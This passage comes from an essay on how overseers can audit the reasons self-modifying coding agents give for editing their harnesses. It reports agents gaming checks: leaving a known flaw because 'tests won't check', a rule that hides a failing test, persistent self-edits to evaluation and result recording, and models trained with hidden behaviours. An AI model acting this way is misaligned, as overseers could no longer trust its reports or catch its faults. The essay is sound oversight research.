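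*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on coding. The researchers examined the full reasoning of four open-weight models in 400 attempts at software tasks and extracted an average of 191 checkable claims per attempt. At least 9.6% of claims were wrong. Claims about how existing code behaved were wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for claims about what the task required.

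The team then worked backwards from the defects in 188 incorrect patches and linked 127 of the patches to at least one wrong claim in the reasoning. In the other 61, they found no wrong claim that they could link directly to a defect. When they replayed an attempt to just before submission and corrected a linked claim, the agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases, usually with a small edit. This is good evidence that written reasoning can help explain a faulty change, but weaker evidence that the wrong claim caused the defect, because a relevant fact could help the agent repair the code whatever had caused the mistake.

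Reasoning can also reveal a motive that the agent would be unlikely to put in a commit message. One model in the study left a known flaw in its code because, as it wrote, "tests won't check". If the agent wrote something similar before adding the 60-second rule, that would be strong evidence that the rule was hiding a failure. If it mentioned only a hang, that would be much weaker evidence of innocence, because models often leave out what influenced them. But it might still name a test and a time that the overseer can look up. *Position* (2026) also describes changing the factor that the model called decisive in its reasoning, to see whether its behaviour changes too.

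Often the overseer won't have the agent's reasoning text. Wang and colleagues used open-weight models because commercial ones typically don't reveal their full reasoning. In SWE-chat, only 11.5% of sessions contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters.

### Checks that take minutes

An overseer doesn't need a detector to find the most common problems. The quotations in this table are invented, apart from the claim about tests.

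| Text by the agent | Quick check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix retry in payment client" | Compare it with the list of changed files | A harness file changed and the text doesn't mention it |
| "Limit test runs to avoid hangs" | Cross out everything a reader could guess from the diff | Nothing is left |
| "All tests pass" | Find the last test run in the trace | There is no run, or no passing result |
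| "Reviewed all 12 failed sessions" | Count the session logs the agent opened | It opened fewer than 12 |
| "Added 20 tests" | Count them in the diff | The numbers differ |

For the first check on pull request 218, the overseer can search the description for any mention of the harness edit:

```
$ gh pr view 218 --json title,body --jq '.title, .body' |
    grep -niE "CLAUDE|AGENTS|instruction|60 seconds"
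```

If this prints nothing, the description almost certainly leaves out the edit. Gong and colleagues also advise reviewers to look for an empty diff, a description that is very short for the amount of code, and leftover template text.

Test claims take slightly more care. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives a list of common Python test commands that works as a search of the trace, here saved as a text file:

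```
$ grep -nE "pytest|unittest|tox|nox|make test" session.log
```

A matching command may only search through test files, so the overseer has to read the command and its output. The paper counts a run as passed if its summary shows passes and no failures, as failed if the summary shows a failure or an error, and as unknown otherwise. A run that the 60-second rule cut short would normally have no summary, so it would count as unknown. The agent's claim that "All tests pass" would then have no support, even though the agent never saw a failure.

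An overseer with many changes to check could have a model make the comparisons and require it to quote the line of the trace behind each verdict. It is worth checking about 20 of the verdicts by hand, starting with the claims the model accepted. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample, 37 of the 44 disagreements were claims that the model accepted but that were rejected in the human coding.

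## Testing a stated reason against earlier events and later results

An agent's message can pass all those quick checks and still give the wrong reason for an edit. To test the reason, the overseer has to compare it with events outside the message. The quickest test is to look in the session trace for the event the agent cited, which takes minutes if the trace has survived. Checking whether the expected effect appeared takes longer, because it requires results from before and after the edit. The most demanding test is replay, which means running the agent again with and without the edit, sometimes a hundred times or more.

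### Looking back for the event

A stated reason is grounded if independent records show that the event it refers to happened before the change. The overseer should compare the time of the event with the time of the edit in the trace, not the commit time. An agent may commit half an hour after editing a file, and events in between cannot have prompted the edit.

The commit for the 60-second rule gives no need, so the overseer has to look for events that would support any of the three rival explanations: a hanging test, the cost of computing, or a failing test. (The output is again invented and shortened.)

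```
$ grep -nE "pytest|FAILED|budget|CLAUDE.md" session.log
212: 14:02:11 run      pytest tests/test_retry.py
214: 14:30:02 stopped  pytest tests/test_retry.py (no output)
231: 14:41:37 run      pytest tests/test_retry.py -k backoff
232: 14:44:50 result   FAILED test_backoff_limit (190 s)
240: 14:52:19 edit     CLAUDE.md
```

A test run hung before the edit, and a slow test failed less than eight minutes before the edit. If the agent had written that it added the rule because of a hang, the earlier hang would support that reason, but the reason could still leave out the event that mattered more.

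The best evidence on how often agents' reasons are grounded comes from Treude and Baltes (2026), in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* They ran Claude Code with Opus 5.5 on 30 issues from SWE-bench Verified. After each session, they resumed it and invoked /retro, a public set of instructions that has the agent review the session and propose changes to its harness for a person to approve. The 30 reviews produced 125 proposals, of which 101 cited an event in the session, 19 relied on general principle, and 5 were only indirectly connected to what had happened.

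Two language models did the first round of sorting, one from the full traces and the other from excerpts. They agreed on the type of justification for 109 of the 125 proposals (Cohen's kappa 0.67). They also agreed on the type of change for 109, but with a kappa of 0.84. Kappa is lower for justifications because most proposals cite an event, so two coders would often agree by chance. Treude settled the disagreements. The count of 101 is a reasonable estimate, but agreement between two models doesn't show that two people would have agreed.

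Eighteen of the 19 proposals based on principle recommended lint checks, which scan code automatically for style problems and likely mistakes. They came from the /retro instructions, which tell the agent to treat a repository without such checks as "a finding". The agent made lint proposals in 29 of the 30 sessions. If the trace contains no event behind a stated reason, the overseer should read the agent's instructions before concluding that the agent invented the reason.

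The share of grounded reasons is probably lower for edits that agents make while doing other work. In this study, the agent had just finished the session and had been told to review it, and Treude and Baltes chose 20 of the 30 issues from repositories where they had already seen problems with the environment. Vague reasons are also easy to ground. In 24 of the 30 sessions, the trace contained a failed command, a repeated command or more than one test runner, so "a command kept failing" would find some support in most sessions. A reason that names a file and a time is much less likely to match the trace by accident.

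A reader who knows the stated reason may also read the trace too generously. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in bug fixing. Its tool gives a model the patch and the trace with the bug report removed, prompts it to infer what problem the patch appears to solve, and compares the answer with the report. This check is part of a longer procedure that sends doubtful patches back for revision, and it helped raise the share of issues solved with GPT-5-mini from 56.2% to 63.2%.

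An overseer could adapt the idea by giving a model the diff and the trace from before the edit, hiding the commit message, and asking what need the edit met. Li and colleagues did not try this on harness edits, and a one-line rule gives the model little information. For the 60-second rule, a good answer would mention both the hang and the failure.

### Real events, mixed results

An edit with a grounded reason may still do nothing useful. Treude and Baltes had the agent implement 24 of its proposals, and 11 of these led to changes they could try on other issues from the same repository. For comparison, they added a twelfth change they wrote themselves from a proposal based on principle. For each trial, they picked an issue where the problem the change addressed could occur, then ran five sessions with the change and five without, all in fresh containers. They tried one change on two issues,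 making 13 trials.

In seven of the trials, the problem occurred in at least three of the five sessions without the change, so the comparison could show whether the change helped. Two of those seven changes eliminated the behaviour they targeted, one made it rarer, and four made no difference.

The clearest success was in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In the original session, the agent tried to run tests with pytest, which wasn't installed, before it found the project's own test command. The agent proposed a CLAUDE.md file that named the right command. On the later issue, the agent tried pytest first in all five sessions without the file and in none of the five with it. But the file also included an instruction to run the project's lint checks before finishing. The agent ran them in every session with the file, and the median time rose from 88 to 156 seconds.

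The agent titled this proposal "No pointer to the test runner". That reason is true but explains only the first line. An overseer who checked that reason against the trace would find the failed pytest call and might then approve both lines. Testing each line of an edit separately is safer, as it is for a commit that mixes unrelated changes.

All four changes that made no difference included lists of tests already known to fail, and later sessions ran into failures that weren't on the lists. One list for Sphinx, a documentation tool, included an instruction to treat any unlisted failure as the result of the agent's own edits. In four of the five sessions with this list on an unrelated issue, the agent compared test results before and after its edits, which the list was meant to make unnecessary. It did so in none of the five sessions without the list. The median time was 245 seconds with the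 list and 82 seconds without it.

These trials had five sessions on each side and used issues chosen to bring out the problem, so they don't show how often such edits help in general. They suggest checking, for any later session, whether the problem arose, whether the agent consulted the edit, and whether it then acted differently. For example, a session that finished smoothly is no evidence for the 60-second rule if none of its tests would have run for more than a minute.

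### Looking forward for the predicted effect

A later result is easier to interpret if the agent wrote down beforehand what it expected. The system in *Agentic Harness Engineering* requires this for every edit. Each round has six steps:

1. The system runs the current harness twice on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.
2. It converts the traces to a standard format.
3. From the second round on, it compares the previous round's predictions with the tasks whose results changed, gives each edit a verdict, and reverts the edits it rejects.
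4. A debugging agent reads the traces and writes a report on each task, including the cause of any failure.
5. An evolving agent reads the reports and verdicts, edits the harness with one commit per change, and files a change manifest.
6. The system tags the round in Git and keeps the best harness so far.

Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. The evolving agent can write only to the harness, so it can't improve its verdicts by changing the traces or the scoring.

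The manifest is a short structured file. For the 60-second rule, it might have contained this entry:

```
{
  "id": "chg-1",
  "type": "new",
  "description": "Stop any test run after 60 seconds",
  "files": ["CLAUDE.md"],
  "failure_pattern": "A test run hangs until the session ends",
  "predicted_fixes": ["sessions that run tests/test_retry.py"],
  "risk_tasks": ["sessions that need the full test suite"],
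  "constraint_level": "prompt",
  "why_this_component": "The agent cannot edit the enforced limit"
}
```

The field names come from the paper, where the predictions list benchmark tasks by name. An ordinary project rarely repeats a task, so the agent would have to name a kind of session instead. In the last field, the agent explains why it changed this part of the harness and not another, which records some of the constraints and alternatives that most self-modifying systems leave out.

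The predictions were much better than chance for improvements but not for damage:

| Prediction | Precision | Precision by chance | Recall | Recall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits will fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits may break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent predicted about half of the fixes that occurred, which suggests that its diagnoses were often informative, but about two thirds of the fixes it predicted did not happen. Over nine rounds, it named 43 tasks as at risk, of which 5 got worse, and missed 40 others that got worse. An overseer should therefore give little weight to an empty list of risks.

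Some of these hits and misses are luck, because each task has only two runs. Suppose a task passes half the time and an edit has no effect on it. Its number of passes will still rise from one round to the next 31% of the time and fall 31% of the time.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *VERSE*. In 18 logged runs of systems that edit an agent's harness, only one in ten of the tasks that edits were supposed to fix passed in the next run. They also reran tasks whose results had changed on a separate validation set, and half of the changes disappeared. The changes that held up were 148 tasks fixed and 134 broken. The model that wrote the edits was fairly small, which may explain why its predictions did worse than those in *Agentic Harness Engineering*.

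A summary verdict can hide such misses. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, publish a complete manifest from a system that fixes bugs in C++ projects. The agent had noticed that its fixes often failed because it also edited test files, which then clashed with the grader's own tests. It added a rule against editing them and predicted that 16 named tasks would now pass. The next evaluation listed one predicted fix as confirmed and four as missed, but the verdict was "confirmed" because the overall score had risen from 10.0 to 62.5. The diagnosis was probably right, since the gain was so large. But the system judges all the edits in a round together, so anyone checking a single edit should read the results for each task as well as the verdict.

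### Whether a prediction can replace a reason

*Agentic Harness Engineering* describes a manifest entry as "a contract rather than a rationale". An agent can nearly always justify an edit after the fact, but if it makes a prediction in advance, the system can revert the edit when the prediction fails. *Harness-R1* (2026) makes the related argument that models prompted to edit a harness write plausible changes but can't tell whether a change helps, because they never rerun the agent.

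This is a good argument for requiring predictions, but not for dropping reasons, because an edit can succeed for a reason other than the one stated. One early edit in the paper had an unforeseen success. It added eight general rules to the agent's prompt and came with a list of 14 tasks it should fix. The list did not include a task about rebuilding a damaged database, which had passed one of its two runs. After the edit, that task passed both runs in every later round, and the paper traces the improvement to four of the new rules. A fix that the agent did predict could also happen in a way it never considered, and the verdict would then support the wrong explanation.

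Two edits can also share a prediction. In the fifth round, one edit added an instruction not to delete finished work, and another made the shell tool block such deletions. Both came with the prediction that the same four tasks would improve, so the task results couldn't show which edit was responsible for an improvement. The traces from one of those tasks could, because they show the agent attempting the deletion and the tool blocking it.

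A third edit from the same study, which closely resembles the 60-second rule, let the agent set its own time limit for each shell command. According to the manifest entry, the edit was needed because agents wasted time waiting until they hit the default limit of five minutes. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same edit as a fix for a harness that cut long setup commands short. The first problem calls for shorter waits and the second for longer ones, but either could have produced the same list of tasks to fix.

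A result helps to decide between two reasons only if they make it unequally likely. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rival reasons and $o$ is the result, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid o)}{P(r_2 \mid o)} = \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)} \times \frac{P(o \mid r_1)}{P(o \mid r_2)}$$

The last fraction is close to 1 for a prediction such as "test runs will take less time", which would come true whatever the agent's reason for the 60-second rule. The overseer needs results on which the explanations differ:

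| Result to check | If tests were hanging | If computing was costly | If a test was failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that stall | Fewer | About the same | About the same |
| Output of the runs that the rule cut off | None | Normal progress | Normal progress |
| The same tests, run to the end | They never finish | They pass | At least one fails |

Agents' predictions may become more accurate. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds a component to hyperagents that predicts how an edit will affect each task and learns from its past errors, and reports up to 46% higher average performance. Better predictions would make an edit's effects easier to check, but a prediction is weak evidence of why the agent wanted the edit.

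### Running the agent with and without the edit

Rereading the same records can settle only so much. Wang and colleagues prove a limit for the case where a failure has one of two possible causes and each calls for a different repair. Let $\lambda$ be the prior probability of the first cause, and let $\beta_0$ measure how far the existing evidence overlaps under the two causes, from 0 if it identifies the cause to 1 if it is equally likely under both. Without new evidence, the probability of choosing the wrong repair is at least

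$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\beta_0^2$$

If the causes are equally likely and the overlap is 0.8, the chance of error is at least 16%, however carefully anyone studies the trace. Models also don't always come close to the best possible reading. When the team planted faulty steps in agents' work, a model reading the traces named the right step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time.

Replay provides new evidence. The trials by Treude and Baltes are a simple form of it, since each compares sessions that differ only in the edit. The agent wrote the 60-second rule in CLAUDE.md in June, but a commit in September moved it to AGENTS.md. To set up the two versions with Git, the overseer therefore deletes the line from AGENTS.md in one of them:

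```
$ git worktree add --detach ../with HEAD
$ git worktree add --detach ../without HEAD
$ sed -i '/after 60 seconds/d' ../without/AGENTS.md
```

Each copy should then go into its own container, because otherwise both would share the notes in the user's home directory. These commands start from today's harness, which is right for deciding whether to keep the rule. To learn what the rule did in June, the overseer would start from the June commit, and the result may differ because edits interact. *Agentic Harness Engineering* reports gains that sum to 11.1 points when the memory, tools and middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps) were each added alone to the original harness, but a gain of only 7.3 points from the full set of changes.

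Undoing an edit can be harder than deleting a line. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent changing a setting from 30 seconds to 60. The new state contains only the 60, so nobody can restore the old value unless it was recorded. Git records old values for tracked files, but not for ignored settings files, background processes or registered tools.

The team had a model write changes to a simulated harness and a procedure to undo each one, then tested each procedure from many starting states. The procedure failed for 197 (41.2%) of the 478 changes that improved the agent's abilities. None of these failures came from tasks about simple settings like the time limit. Many involved changes that the original undo commands could not reverse, such as reordering middleware. With a richer set of commands and up to four attempts, the model found a working procedure for 180 of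 the 197.

Saving a copy of the affected state before the edit is simpler than using EvoUndo and worked better. When other changes had touched different parts of the harness, saved copies restored the earlier state in all 300 cases and EvoUndo in 243. When the changes had touched the same part, copies succeeded in 159 of 300 cases and EvoUndo in 131. It may therefore be impossible to cleanly remove an old edit that later edits have built on. Neither method reverses effects outside the harness, such as a message the agent has sent.

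Replay would also need fewer model calls if the agent kept a more complete log. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which records every event in an append-only log, including each model request and response. It can rebuild any earlier state without calling the model by looking up the recorded response to each identical request. It can also fork a run by copying the log up to a chosen event, changing something, and letting the agent continue from there. It can then list the differences between the two outcomes.

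Nakajima suggests judging a self-modification by applying the proposed edit in a fork and comparing the result with the original run. The paper doesn't test this. In its demonstration, an investment research task with 671 events and 103 model calls, no agent edits itself.

The fork would save only the work done before an edit to an instruction file. The file's text is part of each request, so once a line changes, no later request matches a recorded one and the model has to answer them all again. Tools also run live after the fork, so a database that never responded in June may respond now.

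### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends mostly on how large the effect is. In the SymPy trial, the unwanted behaviour fell from five sessions out of five to none. If the file had no effect, a difference that large would occur less than 1% of the time. The other change that eliminated the behaviour it targeted was a list of known failures for the astronomy library Astropy. That behaviour fell from three sessions out of five to none, which would happen by chance about 17% of the time.

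Let $p_0$ be the share of sessions that stall without the edit and $p_1$ the share that stall with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the overseer needs roughly this many runs on each side:

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a fall in how often a problem occurs from 60% to 10% takes about 11 runs with the change and 11 without it. A fall from 30% to 10% takes about 59 of each, and a fall from 20% to 10% about 197. The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to choose a task that triggers the problem nearly every time. Treude and Baltes tried to do this, but in five of their trials at most one of the sessions without the change ran into the problem.

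Both versions of the harness need fresh runs because a task chosen because it failed once will sometimes pass on a second attempt without any edit. Comparing new runs with the old failure therefore makes the edit look better than it is. In an experiment in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), the old and new agents each attempt every task three more times, and the analysis separates gains on tasks that had failed from changes on tasks that had passed. Wang and colleagues use a safeguard that needs fewer runs, counting a task as fixed only if it passes twice in a row. If a task has a 30% chance of passing and the edit doesn't affect it, this rule reduces the chance of wrongly counting it as fixed to 9%.

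### Effect without motive

Replay, like a selection score, measures what an edit does. It can't show why the agent made the edit, no matter how many runs the overseer does.

A different kind of rerun gives more direct evidence of the motive. The overseer could use a log like ActiveGraph's to restore the session to the moment before the edit, then change one of the earlier events and see whether the agent still writes the rule. If it writes the rule after a failing test with no hang, but not after a hang with no failing test, the failing test seems to have influenced the edit more than the hang did. Wang and colleagues built a similar tool for diagnosing failures, which removes or replaces one step of a recorded run and replays the rest.

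Rerunning the agent from the same situation would take many runs and the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn. The results would show what the agent tends to do in such a situation. That is good evidence about the original decision, but the agent may have acted differently that time.

### Applying the tests to the 60-second rule

The trace shows a hang and a failing test before the edit, and no mention of a budget. It therefore doesn't support cost as the reason for the edit, but it does support the other two explanations.

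The agent left no prediction, so the overseer has to look for results that would differ depending on which explanation is right. Suppose that 6 of the 40 sessions before the edit stalled, and none of the 40 after it did. That suggests the rule prevents stalls, although a model update or another change to the harness in the same weeks could have had the same effect. The drop in stalls doesn't show whether the rule also hides failures.

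The overseer can find that out without running the agent at all, by running the tests from the June commit directly:

```
$ git worktree add --detach ../june e83b0d7
$ cd ../june
$ timeout 30m pytest tests/test_retry.py -k "not backoff"
$ timeout 30m pytest tests/test_retry.py -k backoff
```

If the first run is still waiting for a database when the half hour is up, and the second fails after 190 seconds, as it did in June, then both problems are real, and a 60-second limit hides the second one.

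Replay can show how much this matters today. The overseer first fixes the hang so that it can't affect the comparison, then gives the agent a small task in the retry code, ten times with the rule and ten times without. Suppose the agent reports the failing test in nine of the ten sessions without the rule and in only one of the ten with it. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference, so the rule is suppressing a warning that the team needs.

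On that evidence, the overseer should remove the rule, ask for an enforced limit well above 190 seconds, and rerun the slow test on the changes the team has accepted since June. These steps are justified whether the agent was thinking of the hang or of the failure. The motive matters more for deciding how widely to search for other edits that weaken a check. Since it can't be determined from the records, I think the overseer should search for such edits.

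## Scoring an audit of past self-modifications

Explaining the 60-second rule took a version history, a session trace and several test runs. Someone choosing between two agents, or deciding whether a new rule for commit messages is working, needs to know how often investigators can find the reason for a change. They can find out with an audit, in which investigators look for the reason behind each harness commit in a sample and count the results the same way each time.

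### Four measures

Suppose the sample has $n$ changes, and the records state rationale component $k$ (the need, say) for $s_k$ of them. The coverage of that component is

$$C_k = \frac{s_k}{n}$$

Each component gets its own score. The investigators have to agree in advance which records to read, because coverage based on commit messages alone can't be compared with coverage that also includes issues and pull requests.

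If the trace confirms $g$ of the $s$ stated needs, the share of stated reasons that are grounded is

$$G = \frac{g}{s}$$

Two investigators label the sample separately. If they agree on a proportion $p_o$ of the changes, and would agree on $p_e$ by chance given how often each says yes, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The last measure is hours per change explained, which is the total hours $H$, including failed searches, divided by $g$. Dividing by the number of changes examined instead would give a good score to an agent that leaves no records, because such an agent is quick to audit.

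### An invented audit

The figures in this example are invented. An agent has made 200 harness commits, and two investigators check 60 of them for a stated need.

| | B finds a need | B finds none |
|---|---|---|
| **A finds a need** | 30 | 4 |
| **A finds none** | 5 | 21 |

They agree on 51 of the 60, so $p_o$ is 0.85. A finds a need in 34 commits and B in 35, which gives

$$p_e = \frac{34}{60}\cdot\frac{35}{60} + \frac{26}{60}\cdot\frac{25}{60} = 0.51, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.85-0.51}{1-0.51} \approx 0.69$$

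That is respectable for this kind of work. Sun and colleagues started at 0.58 and reached 0.79 over six rounds, and refined their written rules after each one. Auditors should therefore settle their rules on practice commits before counting anything.

After discussing the nine disagreements, the investigators accept three more needs, for a total of 33. Coverage is 55%. The Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for a proportion, is

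$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.55$, $n = 60$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is $(0.582 \pm 0.130)/1.064$, or about 42 to 67%. The investigators then look for each stated need in the trace and confirm 24, which is 40% of the sample (interval about 29 to 53%) and 73% of the stated needs.

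The agent stated a need in 55% of the commits, but an overseer can rely on only the 40% where that need was confirmed. In the nine commits that make up the gap, the agent gave a reason that nobody could confirm. They are 15% of the sample, with an interval of about 8 to 26%. The overlap between the intervals for the 55% and the 40% doesn't mean the gap might be zero, because both figures come from the same commits and every confirmed need is also a stated one.

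Reading the records takes 60 hours and checking the traces takes 12, an average of three hours per explained change. The reading time is realistic, since Sun and colleagues needed about an hour per commit to label it and resolve disagreements, without checking any traces.

Suppose a second agent states a need for 45 of 60 commits, and the investigators again confirm 24. Its coverage is 20 points higher than the first agent's, but an overseer can rely on no more of its reasons. Its grounded share is lower, at 53% compared with 73%. The grounded share can also mislead, because an agent that gave only one accurate reason in 60 commits would score 100%. It's safer to compare agents on $g/n$, which is 40% for both agents here, and use the other measures to explain any difference.

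Samples of 60 commits can detect only large differences. By the formula used earlier for replay, the overseer needs about 94 commits from each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in confirmed needs from 40% to 60%. To compare two record-keeping rules, the overseer could assign one to each session at random. Otherwise, a month of easy changes might make the newer rule look better. The investigators shouldn't know which rule applied, although the format of the records may reveal it.

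### Missing reasons and contradicted reasons

The 36 commits without a confirmed need fall into three groups that call for different responses.

| Result | Commits | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Need stated and confirmed | 24 | Judge whether it still applies |
| Need stated, no evidence either way | 6 | Keep traces longer, or ask for names and times |
| Need stated, trace contradicts it | 3 | Look for the real cause and check the agent's other edits |
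| No need recorded | 27 | Require a reason with each edit |

If the audit combined the last two rows as "unexplained", it would not distinguish an agent that gives no reasons from one that gives false ones. It would also hide a likely side effect of requiring reasons. The agent might fill the field with guesses, which would move commits from the bottom row to the one above.

The contradiction rate should be a share of the reasons the investigators could check. Here that is 3 of 27, or 11%, with an interval of about 4 to 28%. Dividing by all 60 commits would give 5% and reward the agent for not giving reasons.

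Vineis and colleagues' framework for explaining traces makes a similar distinction. It has one label for a requirement that the agent leaves open and for which there is no evidence, and others for cases where the agent's behaviour and the evidence disagree. It also separates evidence in the agent's own words from evidence returned by tools. An audit has to be stricter about the agent's own words, which are enough in this framework for a requirement to count as grounded.

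Investigators often miss the difference between evidence in the agent's own words and evidence from another source. In *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three models answered questions about agents' runs and quoted the passages they relied on. A mechanical rule then identified who had written each passage. The models overstated, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words. A script should therefore check that the trace line cited for each confirmed need is a tool's output.

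### Choosing which changes to examine

Most harness commits edit instructions, so a simple random sample might include almost no changes to memory or control code. The investigators can avoid this by sampling commits to each part of the harness at the same rate. If 120 of the 200 commits change instructions, 40 change tools, 20 change memory and 20 change control code, a rate of 30% gives samples of 36, 12, 6 and 6 commits. Because the rates are equal, the 55% needs no correction for the sampling.

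The investigators should examine every change that touches permissions, logging or tests, because a few such edits can cause most of the harm and a sample could miss them. If three of the 200 commits weaken a check, a random sample of 60 has a 34% chance of containing none of them. File names aren't enough to find these changes, since the 60-second rule affects tests but is in an instruction file. Someone has to read all 200 diffs, or have a model flag every one that might qualify.

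Suppose 20 commits qualify and six are already in the sample. The investigators examine the other 14 and find that 7 of the 20 have a stated need. Adding the 14 to the sample would lower coverage to 38 of 74, or 51%, only because the audit now contains too many risky changes. The correct estimate weights each group $h$ by its share of the history:

$$\hat C = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat C_h = \frac{20}{200}\cdot\frac{7}{20} + \frac{180}{200}\cdot\frac{31}{54} \approx 55\%$$

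The 35% for risky changes deserves its own line in the results, because those are the changes where a missing reason matters most.

Old commits belong in the sample too, since harmful edits can last. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang and colleagues used a model to flag harmful edits. Some that dated from the first ten rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagent runs were still active in the final best agent after 80 to 100 rounds. The targets also varied, with 59% of the flagged edits in the hyperagents affecting evaluation and 30% of those in the Darwin Gödel Machine affecting the recording of results. An audit that looked only at changes to tests would have missed many of these edits.

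### Planting changes with known causes

Investigators can agree often and still be wrong, since they may accept the same plausible event as the cause of a change. To check whether they are right, someone else can plant changes with known causes among the real ones.

For example, the tester copies the project, makes its database stop responding, and gives the agent an ordinary task. If the agent adds a time limit in nearly every such session and in none of the matched sessions with a working database, the unresponsive database is the known cause. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark of deliberately introduced faults that includes a similar comparison with a fault-free run of the same input. The benchmark's designers also remove any marker that would reveal the fault and keep the answers separate. For planted commits, that means using ordinary names and dates and keeping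 the experiment out of the trace.

Making planted material inconspicuous takes work. For another part of their study, Dai and colleagues altered agents' records, then showed a strong model each original beside its altered copy. It took five rounds of repairs before the model could no longer pick out the altered copies more often than chance, and only then did they use the alterations.

Some planted commits should have a message that gives the wrong reason, and others should have no surviving evidence of the cause. For commits without evidence, the correct answer is that the cause can't be determined. Such cases are common. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that developers who had only logs of the agents' outputs could not reliably attribute at least 21% of 184 failures in an existing benchmark.

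An invented test might have 20 planted commits:

| Type of planted commit | Planted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The trace shows the cause | 12 | 9 |
| The message gives a false reason | 4 | 3 |
| No evidence of the cause survives | 4 | 3 |

The investigators recovered 75% of the recoverable causes, so the 40% in the main audit probably understates what the history contains. But only 12 commits had recoverable causes, so the interval runs from about 47% to 91%. The investigators also invented a cause for one commit that had no evidence, an error the main audit could not have revealed.

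The scoring rules have to cover partial answers. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) examines whether investigators can use a trace to distinguish the origin of a failure from its later symptoms. If a database fault caused a session to time out, an investigator who writes "the session ran out of time" has named a symptom and should not get full credit.

Wang and colleagues ran the closest published test to an audit of harness edits. They planted harmful edits in real changes from three self-improving systems and paired each with a harmless edit at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. Of the models that had to find the harmful edits themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol found the most, 86.7%, and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. But it correctly named the obligation the edit violated in only 61.3% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%. The whole test cost about $8 with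 Luna and $244 with Sol.

Scoring the audit required harmless edits as well as harmful ones. A small model trained for the task flagged 83.4% of the harmful edits but also 81.2% of the harmless ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two.

Results also depend on how testers plant what the investigator has to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator try to identify them. With its best tool, the investigator succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, but in 86.6% of runs on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Models that had learned from example conversations were much harder to audit. A test that plants every harness change in the same way could likewise be far too easy.

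None of these studies asked investigators to recover why an agent had edited its harness, so there is no published recovery rate to compare with the invented 75%. Estimating a rate also requires more than one attempt. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that its single team of auditors could not repeat the exercise blind, so it could not estimate how often their methods would succeed.

### When a model can do the labelling

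Having a model read the commits saves an hour of work on each one, but the model's errors affect the coverage figure. Argus, the tool that collects reasons from GitHub records, wrote a need for 33 of its 50 test commits, nine of them wrongly, and missed one real need. Measuring coverage from its output would have given 66%, when the true figure was 50%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction based on a set of items that people have also labelled. If the model reports a proportion $\hat p$, and correctly labels a proportion $q_1$ of the true cases and $q_0$ of the others, the corrected estimate is

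$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For Argus, $q_1$ is 24/25 and $q_0$ is 16/25. The formula turns 66% back into 50%, as it must, because the error rates came from the same data. Suppose Argus then labelled 500 new commits and again reported 66%. Lee and colleagues' interval would run from about 30% to 69%, wider than the one from 60 hand-labelled commits in the invented audit. Most of the uncertainty comes from measuring Argus's errors on only 50 commits, so labelling thousands more by machine would hardly narrow the interval.

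Comparing two agents is riskier still, because one agent's writing style may mislead the grading model more than the other's. The denominator in the formula, called Youden's $J$, measures how well the grading model separates the two kinds of case. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a model grade two other models' answers to biology questions. Its $J$ was 0.09 for one and 0.38 for the other. Comparing the two with a shared set of error rates gave a confident but wrong answer about which was better. Each agent therefore needs its own hand-labelled set.

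Some labelling tasks suit models better than others. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) tested that year's models on ten tasks and judged that a model could safely replace one human rater on seven of them. The models did badly at deciding whether a code change had resolved a warning from an automatic checker. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, people agreed with each other at 0.80 but with the models at only 0.15. This is a concern because the task is close to an auditor's job of comparing a diff with what happened around it, though current models are much stronger.

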